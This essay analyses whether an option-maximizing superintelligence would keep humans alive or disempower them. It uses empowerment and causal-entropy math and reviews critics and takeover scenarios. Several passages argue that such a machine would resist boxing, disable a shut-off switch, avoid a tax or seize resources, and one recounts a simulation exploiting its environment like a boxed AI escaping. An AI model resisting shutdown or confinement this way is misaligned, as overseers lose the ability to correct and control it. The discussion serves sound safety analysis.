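# Whether an option-maximizing superintelligence would preserve or disempower humans

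## What maximizing options means and what counts as losing power

An option-maximizing agent tries to keep as many future states or paths open as possible, by some stated measure. Since 2005, several researchers have proposed that living things behave roughly like such agents, and some have also proposed that intelligence itself is, or tends toward, a drive of this kind. If a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, had this drive, would it keep people alive and let them run their own affairs, or would it push them aside? Optimists expect it to keep people, because diverse agents add possibilities to the world and destruction is hard to undo. Critics answer that people compete with the machine for control over the same states. The two camps often count different things as options.

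The idea of maximizing options predates its mathematical formulation. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, trace it to Oesterreich, who argued in 1979 that agents should act so that different actions have perceivably different outcomes, and to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, whose rule was to always act to increase the number of choices.

The most commonly used measure comes from *Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire. Natural selection corrects behaviour largely through death, and populations are often small, so selection seems to provide far too little information to teach an organism what to do in each situation. The three researchers guessed that organisms have some less wasteful guide that works from moment to moment and is the same for every species. For example, sugar gives a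 bacterium more time, and so more places it can reach and reproduce in. Social rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives people more things they can do. Similarly, players of the board game Othello improved their strategy sharply when they began to count "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. The paper summarizes the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

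The idea that evolution produced such a guide is a hypothesis. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years of work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) regarded none of that work as conclusive. Salge and Polani cite suggestive evidence from experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

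### Counting options in bits

A state is a description of the world at one moment, at a chosen level of detail, so two situations with the same description count as one state. The horizon is how many steps ahead the agent looks when it counts its options.

An agent's options can be measured by how much its choice of action can affect what it later perceives, a quantity that information theory calls channel capacity. Counting the available actions is not enough, because different actions can have the same effect. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the example of an agent that has a hundred different actions but no control, because they all lead to the same perceived result.

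Suppose an observer sees only the state at the horizon and tries to work out from it which actions the agent took. Whatever the observer can learn is information that the actions carried into the future. Its average amount is the mutual information I(A; S), where A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is the state at the horizon. The unit is the bit, enough to settle one yes-or-no question between two equally likely answers. The amount also depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so the definition takes the most favourable pattern of use. Empowerment is that maximum:

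E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) ranges over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | A). The first term is the entropy of the future state, which is high when many different states are about equally likely. The second is the uncertainty about that state that remains once the agent's actions are known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a high score therefore requires many different possible outcomes that follow predictably from the agent's actions.

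In a deterministic world each action has exactly one result, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment equals log2 N. A person in a locked room with four floor cells, and a horizon long enough to walk to any of them, has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment and could signal the answers to two yes-or-no questions by choosing where to stand. A key that brings the number of reachable cells to 16 raises empowerment to 4 bits, because each doubling of the reachable states adds one bit.

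Unreliable results lower the score. If a lever should open either the left door or the right door but opens the wrong one 11 times in 100, its user has only about half a bit instead of one, even though both outcomes are still possible. If it opens the wrong door half the time, the user has zero bits, because either door may open but the user can't influence which one.

The score also depends on what the description of the world includes. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the state includes the feeling in one's hands, but not if the state is only the page now showing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls the part of the future state used to measure options the "sensor".

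A small simulation by Klyubin and colleagues shows how much the sensor matters. An agent on an endless grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. When the researchers added a box that the agent couldn't move, the box blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell as low as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and the sensor included the box's position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now bring about some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but the sensor left it out, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box did not exist, even though the agent's physical abilities were the same as in the previous case. The simulation involved only a box, which has no plans of its own as a person does.

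The horizon matters just as much. With a horizon of one step, an agent that can move to every neighbouring cell but is walled in just beyond them scores the same as an agent in an open field. A key adds nothing to the score if the rooms it opens are beyond the horizon. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) says more generally that maximizing short-term empowerment will usually lead to different actions than maximizing long-term empowerment.

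A longer horizon isn't always more informative, though. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log2 100, about 6.6 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer any cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". It is a problem for predicting a superintelligence's behavior from this measure, because the more an agent can already do within its horizon, the less counting its options may help it choose what to do next.

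Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, just as someone can want to live near many roads without driving down all of them. Once an agent is dead, none of its actions has any effect, so its empowerment is zero. An option-maximizing agent therefore has a reason to avoid being destroyed, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

Empowerment is one of several related measures of options. Causal path entropy measures how many different paths a system could take within a fixed time, and POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, over many possible goals.

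### Options as an end and options as a means

Most warnings about power-seeking AI concern a machine that gathers options as a means to some other goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among the proposed "convergent instrumental goals", which are useful for a very wide range of final goals (those an agent values for their own sake). Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts how much the claim predicts, since one often cannot rank an agent's choices by power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

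Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that even if power would help an agent, this doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

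An agent that values options as its final goal falls outside this dispute, because it pursues options by definition and has no other values to hold it back. It also behaves differently from an agent that wants options as a means, which eventually gives them up to get what it wants. An Othello player who wants to win will build up mobility and then give it away, since the game ends when nobody can move. A player who cared only about mobility would have a reason to keep the game from ending. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a proxy for survival and reproduction, much as mobility is a proxy for winning, but an option-maximizing superintelligence treats empowerment as the whole goal.

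### Whose options

"Keep options open" does not specify whose options. An agent's own options are the futures it can bring about by its choices. Others' options are the futures that another specified agent or group can bring about by its choices. World possibilities are all the futures that could happen, whatever causes them.

A person can lose every option while the world possibilities stay the same. Suppose a machine straps the person with the 16 cells into a motorized chair and steers it. The person may still end up in any of the 16, so the world possibilities are unchanged. But the person's options have dropped from 4 bits to zero, and the machine has gained up to 4 bits if its sensor includes the position of the chair. World possibilities can also increase without giving anyone an option, as when a storm might drop a branch on any of those cells.

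The original definition covers only the agent's own options, and only as far as the agent can perceive them, but the formula can be used to compute any agent's empowerment. Salge and Polani propose that a robot should attend to its human partner's empowerment to protect the partner, and to its own to preserve itself. How the two interact depends on the situation. Salge and colleagues report that in some of the shared environments Capdepuy simulated, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others all the agents ended up with high empowerment although each pursued only its own.

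### Dead, alive without control, alive with control

A superintelligence may kill people, leave them alive without control over what happens, or leave them alive with control. Preservation means only that people stay alive. Disempowerment means that they lose the ability to affect what happens, whether or not they stay alive.

The measure cannot distinguish the first outcome from the second. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and the person in the steered chair also scores zero. Showing that a machine would keep people alive therefore does not show that it would leave them any options.

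Forecasts of AI takeover that don't assume the AI maximizes options already distinguish these outcomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers a world in which AIs whose goals go badly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. It guesses that about half of the people now living would die and that the chance of extinction would be around 25%, but warns that the topic is very speculative. Keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a slight preference for doing so might be enough. But keeping people in a shelter on an Earth whose oceans have boiled away might also satisfy that preference. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler outcome, in which people live well on a tiny share of the available resources but never get control of more. People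 could also lose power without being conquered. *human empowerment in an ai society* summarizes the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually hand over the economy, the state and culture until these no longer depend on human participation.

"With control" also needs care, because many of the bits may be options that nobody wants. A prisoner with a lamp that can show 1,024 colours has 10 bits of influence over the lamp, more than the 4 bits of the person with the key. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this gap has no limit. A machine that maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer controls with vast influence over irrelevant things to controls that would let the person attain every goal they might have. The paper instead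 measures a person's power by their chance of attaining each of a range of possible goals.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, argues that an AI can gain power without people losing it, because "power" has two meanings. "Power over" someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, has a loser by definition. Legitimate power over others need not, since the members of a basketball team may be glad of a coach who decides how they train. Gaining "power to" need not make anyone else worse off either. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, and the patients can do more as well.

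Empowerment measures an agent's power to do things. The formula for a machine's own options contains its actions and its sensor but no term for anyone else's loss, so a rise in the machine's score does not by itself lower any person's score. Whether people lose power depends on how the machine gets its power and what it does with it. For example, a machine that develops a new mining technique may leave more metal for everyone, whereas one that takes the last easily reached ore leaves less for others. A machine might also seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this motive applies only if the machine is strong enough to dominate people yet weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, and that even then trade might serve it better than force.

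Competition for resources doesn't require such a balance, because a machine can take what people live on even if they are neither useful nor a threat to it. Bales considers the danger greatest when an AI's goals cover long periods and large scales and more is always better. Whether an option-maximizing agent fits that description depends on its horizon and its sensor.

People can also lose power at different scales. Bales calls it incapacitation when people can no longer build a decent daily life, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. For example, people might keep the Earth and run it well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether that should count as disempowerment.

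## The freedom-seeking machine proposed by Alexander Wissner-Gross

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, has argued that a machine that maximizes its future freedom would treat people well. His argument builds on a theory of intelligence he developed with the mathematician Cameron Freer. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) described a force that pushes a system toward situations from which many different futures can follow. They reported that simple simulated objects under this force balanced a pole, used a tool and cooperated. In his talk *A new equation for intelligence* (November 2013), Wissner-Gross presented the formula for this force as an account of intelligence. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he called it probably the closest equivalent to E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen.

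### How the force works

Some ordinary forces come from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. The strength of such a force is the temperature multiplied by how steeply the entropy rises. This entropy is defined over arrangements at a single moment, which Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced with whole paths through time.

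Their calculation starts from the present state of a system, X. Because of random disturbances, many different paths could follow over the next stretch of time, whose length is τ (the Greek letter tau). Each path has some probability, averaged over everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. Causal path entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

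The integral runs over all paths of length τ that start from X, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. The result is high when many paths are about equally likely and low when one of them is nearly certain.

Suppose a walker comes to a junction at every step and picks one of three exits at random. Over four steps there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely paths, or about 6.3 bits of path entropy. A walker at the far end of a corridor, who has no choice for the first two steps, has only 9 paths, or about 3.2 bits. Path entropy therefore rises toward the junctions, and the force points that way:

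F = T ∇S(X, τ)

F is the push on the system in its present state. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which a small change to that state would raise the path entropy fastest, and the steepness of that rise. T, the paper's "causal path temperature", is the strength of the drive, and a thermometer couldn't measure it. Doubling T doubles the push. τ is the horizon.

The force disappears if every place offers the same futures, because then no direction is better than another. It also disappears if the horizon is zero, or if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, because each state then has only one possible future.

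Empowerment doesn't disappear in a deterministic world, because it measures what an agent could choose to do, whereas causal path entropy measures the variety of what might happen, by choice or by chance. In the simulations, this variety comes from random kicks to the driven object. The force pushes the object in a weighted average of the kicks' directions, with more weight on directions that lead to more diverse long-term paths. This diversity includes the movements of everything in the system, not just the driven object.

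Causal path entropy is thus closer to a count of the ways the world could go than of the agent's own options. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the contrast precise with a variant that counts only the effects of the agent's next action and discards variability the agent doesn't control. A machine that filled a warehouse with automatic dice-throwers would raise the warehouse's path entropy without gaining control over anything.

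An experiment with a related measure shows that this can affect behaviour. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a building where one room moved it about at random, whatever it did. The room attracted the agent more when its objective gave more weight to unpredictable outcomes. But the agent also needed food, and it could end up avoiding the room, depending on how much the distant future counted.

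### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation by Wissner-Gross and Freer, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a box, the point farthest from the walls. In another, the force acted on a cart with a hanging pole. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, because from the upright position it takes little energy to send the pole to any other angle. A whirling pole would also have reached every angle, but mostly while spinning in the same direction, so with less variety.

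The researchers modelled the other two simulations on tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stood for an animal, and a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the stuck one, and then pushed the freed disc around. Freeing the disc increased the number of things that could happen next, which was the only goal the researchers had given the large disc.

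The cooperation puzzle copies an experiment in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope to get food. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a handle, and a string joined the handles. The string ran around a movable bar holding a third disc that neither could reach. The force acted on each of the first two discs independently. These two discs lined up and pushed down on the handles together, which brought the third disc close enough for both to knock it about.

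The discs benefited from cooperating because of how the researchers set up the puzzle. They chose the weights and the drag so that pulling together moved the bar with much more force than pulling alone or out of time. They also started the two discs at uneven positions, so that a badly timed push would pull the string away from one of them. Success opened new paths for both. Neither disc could take the other's handle, shut the other out of the reward or do without its help, whereas a superintelligence dealing with people might be able to do all three.

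The tool puzzle also bears on how such a machine would treat people. The small disc used as the tool gained nothing from being knocked into the tube, except that its own movements added to the variety of paths. The formula has no separate term for partners, so whether the driven object treats another object as a partner or as a projectile depends on which produces more paths. The paper compares such agents to living things that compete for material resources, and describes them as "competing to consume future histories".

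Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a gentler result with an agent that could open or close a fence around a pet. The agent left the fence open most of the time when its objective rewarded variety in the pet's location, and about half the time when the objective gave no weight to the variety of states. The agent valued the pet's freedom only for the variety it added, so it might have treated a toy that rolled around at random the same way.

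### Criticism of the physics and of the claims about intelligence

The physicist Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero in the examples that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported. If time is divided into small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step. In those examples the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, so every starting point has the same total entropy. A walker who tosses a coin before each of ten steps has 1,024 possible paths, or 10 bits of entropy, wherever the walk begins, so the force is zero. The walker in the corridor avoids this objection only because the number of exits varies from place to place.

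Kappen grants that walls that absorbed the particle could make a difference, but the walls in the paper bounce it back, which only mirrors its path. Treating time as continuous doesn't solve the problem either, because the entropy then becomes infinite, and a finite version needs a reference motion for comparison, which the paper doesn't specify. Kappen allows a possible exception for the tool and cooperation puzzles, since the sum would no longer apply if the entropy covered only some of the moving parts. That exception wouldn't cover the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't appear to have published a reply.

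If Kappen is right, the stated formula does not explain what the simulated objects did. The objection is much less damaging to option-maximizing in general, because the version by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues includes the agent's choice among its available actions, and the number of available actions varies from state to state.

Another physicist, Canessa (2013), objects in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that a simpler model published about a decade earlier already contained the paper's main relations. Canessa also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

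The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything", a May 2013 New Yorker article (title as listed in Davis's *Writings for a general audience*). The science writer Philip Ball defended the paper and then partly changed his mind. According to Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, one of Marcus and Davis's complaints was that the physics is made up, because real particles don't look ahead. Ball replies that physicists often learn something by asking how a system would behave under a different law. Davis attributed the disagreement to the difference between their fields, saying that physicists may like a short equation that produces roughly intelligent behaviour, while AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about brevity.

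Ball came to agree that the publicity went too far. A video for Entropica, the software behind the simulations, claimed that it could earn money trading stocks, and Ball wondered whether it had only done well in a simple simulation. The video's transcript on Amara confirms that the trading was simulated, describing a "simulated range traded stock".

As supporting evidence, Wissner-Gross told the science website io9 that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. But these programs keep options open only in order to win, as an Othello player does by building up mobility. The simulations and the Go programs therefore give little reason to expect that any superintelligence would seek options for their own sake. People could still build one that did, so the question of how it would treat them remains.

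### Control of all possible futures

In that 2013 interview, io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of "all possible futures". This reverses the usual story of AI takeover, in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. He also thought it conceivable that an AI that kept improving itself would develop this drive even if it started without it.

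Wissner-Gross expected such an AI to resist "boxing", or being confined so that it can't affect the outside world. In an early simulation with a pogo stick, Entropica found a pattern of pushing up and down that would break the simulation, and he compared this to an AI trying to escape from its box. Asked how friendly a superintelligence with this drive would be, he said that there was not yet "a universal answer". He thought cooperation should emerge if it offers more future possibilities than competition, but that depends on the details of the system.

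Wissner-Gross's Edge essay *Engines Of Freedom* is much more hopeful. It argues that freedom-seeking machines should have great empathy for people, because understanding our feelings will help them reach goals that require our collaboration. It adds that destructive acts would be highly unintelligent, because they tend to be hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. Finally, it argues that even a selfish machine should treat people well, because doing so makes it more likely that the machine lives in a universe where greater minds will treat it well.

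### Collaboration and empathy

Someone can understand people's feelings without caring about them. A fraudster may understand a lonely victim's feelings better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to get cooperation the victim will regret.

Agents can also work together without much understanding. The discs in the cooperation puzzle, for example, didn't need to know anything about feelings. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) simulated flocks in which each member chose the move it expected to give it the greatest variety of future views, assuming that its neighbours would keep flying straight ahead. The flock still held together, unless some members had a strong enough preference for a particular direction.

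The argument also applies only to goals that require people's help. A machine that can build its own factories and repair its own hardware has fewer of these goals, and a superintelligence might eventually have none. While it still needs some people, it has a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but that doesn't give it a reason to protect anyone else or to allow more freedom than the work requires.

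### Acts that cannot be undone

The irreversibility argument is the most promising of the three because it relies only on the machine's drive to keep its options open. A machine that burns down the only library in the world loses every future in which it reads the books. If it can't tell which things it will need later, it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

But an irreversible act may still increase the options of whoever does it. Suppose a machine could flood an inhabited valley to power a hydroelectric station, and the extra power would raise the number of different futures it can bring about from 32 (5 bits) to 1,024 (10 bits). By its own count the machine would gain 5 bits, even though the people in the valley would permanently lose their homes.

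The argument is right that a machine with a longer horizon has a reason to wait. If the machine looks far enough ahead to include both the flooding and what it could do with the power afterwards, it counts those 1,024 futures before it builds anything, along with the 32 in which the valley stays dry. That makes 1,056 futures, or 10.04 bits. Flooding the valley would lower the score to 10 bits, so the machine leaves the valley dry by a margin of 0.04 bits.

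This small margin gives the people in the valley little protection. If they might block the dam, waiting could leave the machine with only its original 5 bits. Assuming it averages its score over the two outcomes, a 1% chance that they succeed is enough to make flooding the valley now the better choice. Even if they can't resist, their protection depends on the machine's horizon and sensor. The margin vanishes if the sensor covers what the machine can do with the power but not the valley, since the dry valley then adds no separate futures.

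Even where the argument works, it protects people's lives better than their freedom. A machine could not undo killing everyone in the valley, but it could release people it had locked up. It could then choose whether they were free or confined, and they could not. A careful option-maximizer might therefore avoid extinction and still disempower everyone, as long as it could reverse that later.

The drive also allows some steps that close off options. In the talk, Wissner-Gross compared goals to a tunnel, where a traveller accepts having only one way to go for a while in order to reach many more places at the other end. An AI with this drive would have the same reason to fight a war or seize land if it expected to have many more options afterward.

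### Being kind in the hope of kindness from stronger minds

The essay's final argument is that a machine should treat its own behaviour as evidence of how other minds will behave. If minds tend to reason alike, a machine that decides to be kind to weaker minds learns that a stronger mind may well decide the same. According to the text published by Edge, "many supporters of animal rights" have already realized this about people and animals.

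As stated, this argument is about the probability of good treatment. To be about options, it needs the further premise that a stronger mind's kindness would leave the machine more futures to choose from. That premise is plausible, since a stronger mind could destroy or confine the machine. But the machine's kindness to people would only change what it should expect, without bringing the stronger mind into existence or making it kind. Empowerment counts what an agent's actions can bring about, so a machine that maximizes it would gain nothing from evidence that a stronger mind will be kind. For the argument to work, the machine would also need a decision theory that treats good news about the world as a reason to act.

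In a more ordinary version of the argument, a stronger mind finds out how the machine treated people and rewards or punishes it. This version does concern options, because the machine's conduct would affect its own future. It works only if the machine thinks a stronger mind is likely to exist, learn what happened and care about people. A machine that expected to remain the most powerful mind would have little reason to worry about being punished.

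The comparison with animals isn't very reassuring. People have had the same argument available for as long as they have wondered about gods or aliens, and they have kept farming animals. If how people treat weaker minds is evidence of how a stronger mind would treat people, then this record counts against the hope that a superintelligence would preserve humans.

### The comparison with trading algorithms

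Wissner-Gross suggests that financial trading may already give a preview of life alongside freedom-seeking machines. io9 reports his view that trading algorithms compete with one another for scarce resources and have become "somewhat apathetic" to human economies. Events on slower human timescales, such as changes in a company's real value, hardly affect their success. According to the essay, algorithms trade mainly among themselves on timescales below 500 milliseconds, while everyone else trades on slower ones.

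A superintelligence that lost interest in people in this way might leave them alone. But its indifference would protect people only while it needed different things than they did. Algorithms that trade in milliseconds still need land and electricity that people could use, and a much larger machine economy would need much more of both. The essay also describes wealth as arguably just a measure of freedom, and says that markets tend to transfer wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. Together, these claims imply that the machines would gain freedom partly by reducing people's freedom.

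Trading algorithms are an imperfect model because they try to make money for owners who can turn them off, and exchanges can halt trading. Their good behaviour may come more from these controls than from any drive of their own. Wissner-Gross wants similar controls for advanced AI. He suggests that market circuit breakers could become a way to cut AIs off from the outside world, reporting rules for large traders could become licences for AIs, and governments could tax intelligence.

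These proposals conflict with what he told io9 about boxing. Cutting off an AI removes almost all of its influence over the future, so a machine that maximized its own options would have a strong reason to disable the switch in advance. If wealth is a measure of freedom, the machine would also have a reason to avoid the tax.

### Maximizing humanity's freedom instead

In the essay, Wissner-Gross also suggests that, "for safety", people should consider building machines that maximize humanity's future freedom of action instead of the machines' own. He expects such machines to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a side effect, much as Salge and Polani hoped to replace those laws with empowerment. This precaution would be unnecessary if the arguments for kindness were fully reliable.

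Under this proposal, the machine would value its own power only as a means of giving people more options. This removes the most direct conflict, because the machine would no longer gain by taking people's options for its own use. Later experiments on maximizing another agent's options tested this kind of goal.

The result would depend on how the machine measured people's options. Under causal path entropy, it could increase the variety of human futures by drawing lots each morning to decide where everyone lives and works. People's lives could then take many more paths, but people wouldn't choose which ones. A measure of control such as empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't count outcomes that people can't influence.

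It would also depend on what "humanity" means. Humanity doesn't make choices as a single agent, so the machine needs a rule for combining the options of billions of people, and the essay doesn't offer one. A machine that adds up everyone's options may still flood the valley if the electricity gives people in the cities more options than the people in the valley lose.

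## The argument that humans are worth keeping as a source of novelty

Another argument for optimism is that people are worth keeping because they produce things that nobody could have planned. Plant breeders value the wild relatives of wheat for a similar reason. One of these plants may carry resistance to a disease that hasn't appeared yet, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Applied to people and a superintelligence, the argument has five premises:

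1. A superintelligence can't predict which knowledge, abilities or resources it will need in the distant future.
2. It therefore has a reason to keep many different futures open, whatever its final goals are.
3. People are independent agents who produce ideas, discoveries and ways of living that it couldn't produce alone.
4. Killing people would close the futures that contain these things, and coercing people would close many of them.
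5. No other use of the resources that people occupy would open as many futures.

If all five claims are true, the machine should keep people alive and leave them free. The fifth is easy to overlook, but if it is false, other considerations might outweigh the machine's good reason to keep people.

If an AI values options only as a means to other goals, Tarsney's doubts about convergent instrumental goals apply to the second premise. The AI's uncertainty may also shrink as it learns.

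The argument also depends on whose options people add to. A new poem or religion adds possibilities to the world, but it adds to the machine's own options only if the machine can perceive it and use it. Unpredictable people who keep interfering with the machine's actions can even lower its empowerment, as the unreliable lever did for its user. A machine that counts only its own options would therefore benefit from people's useful inventions but not from their freedom to surprise it.

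*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* makes a similar case about an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow. People would offer it information, creativity and innovation, and help maintain the electricity supply and electronic parts it runs on.

Even if every premise is true, people are safe only while they make more futures possible than they rule out. A society that stopped inventing things, or that was about to start a nuclear war, might lose its protection. The argument also depends on other AIs behaving in the same way, because one AI that grabbed resources while the rest held back might come to dominate them.

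Nobody knows how to measure the possible futures that people create. Possible proxies include the number of species and cultures, or the rate at which new ideas appear, but a machine could raise that rate by generating trivial ideas. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* proposes that a maximizing AI should aim for the greatest diversity of states in the universe, giving more weight to states that differ more. A cat and a chair, for example, would count as more diverse than a cat and a dog. But someone still has to decide which differences count, because a cat is also very close to a person when compared by chemical composition.

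### Interest instead of options

Elon Musk has made a similar argument. In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, he said that a maximally curious AI would probably be the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that an AI that eliminated people would gain very few extra robots or solar cells but lose both the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop.

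Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that people are more interesting than rocks, and that variety matters as well as quantity. This answer doesn't settle the question, because a superintelligence could make many things more interesting than rocks.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI, he writes, might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest, as researchers have after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and then returned to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

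Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, also expects AIs' interest in life to fade. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he writes that some AIs will stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, while most will care more about opportunities in space.

A superintelligence that valued humans for the options they provide would have a somewhat stronger reason to protect them than one that valued them only for being interesting. Even if it found people uninteresting, it might keep them in case they someday produced something it needed. It would lose that reason once it could predict what they would produce or get the same things with fewer resources.

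### Whether a machine could produce the novelty itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) respond to this argument in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if diverse perspectives help a superintelligence, it could get them without humans by designing a wide range of AI minds. These minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and they would use much less energy.

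Yudkowsky and Soares point to chess, where a person working with an AI now plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

Chess is weak evidence about novelty, though, because it has fixed rules and everyone agrees on who has won, while the novelty argument concerns things whose value nobody can judge yet. Minds designed by one superintelligence might also share its blind spots. Humans have a separate origin, and this independence may be harder to replace than their diversity. A superintelligence could try to imitate it by evolving minds from random starting points, but it might not be able to tell whether it had succeeded.

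A machine might also satisfy its measure of novelty with things that people would find worthless. Schmidhuber proposed giving AIs the goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observe, and expected them to value people as producers of science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective* recounts that Yudkowsky replied at a 2009 conference that such an AI could build devices that expand a short hidden seed number into a long stream of seemingly random data. When a device revealed its seed, the AI would have a simple explanation of the whole stream. It could collect explanations this way thousands or millions of times faster than by talking to people.

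This reply addresses one particular goal, and a different measure of novelty might rule out the trick. But that measure would have to rank a new theorem above a page of random digits, and it would also have to work for kinds of novelty its designers had never imagined.

The same page describes an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured slow population growth. Growth did slow, but none of the beetles held back from eating. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. The experiment shows that strong pressure on one measure can produce results nobody had in mind, but it is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do, because natural selection doesn't plan.

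Supporters of the novelty argument can answer that some novelty can't be predicted by any shortcut. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that no method can speed up certain computations. If human history is irreducible, even a superintelligence can't work out what people would invent over the next thousand years without going through all the steps. But the weather on Jupiter may be just as irreducible, so this doesn't explain why people in particular are worth keeping. The steps also don't have to happen in living people, since a detailed enough simulation would go through them too.

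### Records, simulations and small populations

Plant breeders can preserve a wild wheat by freezing some of its seeds, even if someone then builds on the meadow where it grew. A superintelligence could similarly store human genetic data instead of keeping people alive. A human genome sequence takes up less than a gigabyte. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a stingy superintelligence that lets everyone die and restarts humanity at a more convenient time, using genetic data, internet archives and an initial society of AIs pretending to be human.

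In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider other substitutes for living people. An AI might preserve people's brains, record how their atoms were arranged, or occasionally run working digital copies of them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and learn most of what it wanted from crude simulations.

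Storing humanity in an archive suits an option-maximizing agent particularly well. If the agent can revive humanity from the archive, it keeps that option and gains other uses for the land, though it might never have a reason to revive anyone.

The best reply is that copies leave things out. Frozen seeds don't adapt to new diseases as plants in a meadow do. Likewise, an archive of humanity invents nothing, and it lacks unrecorded skills and memories. Since the machine can't tell which of these it will need, it has a reason to keep living humans at least until it has tested the copy. That reason weakens as copies improve, and a very detailed simulation would keep inventing things as living people do.

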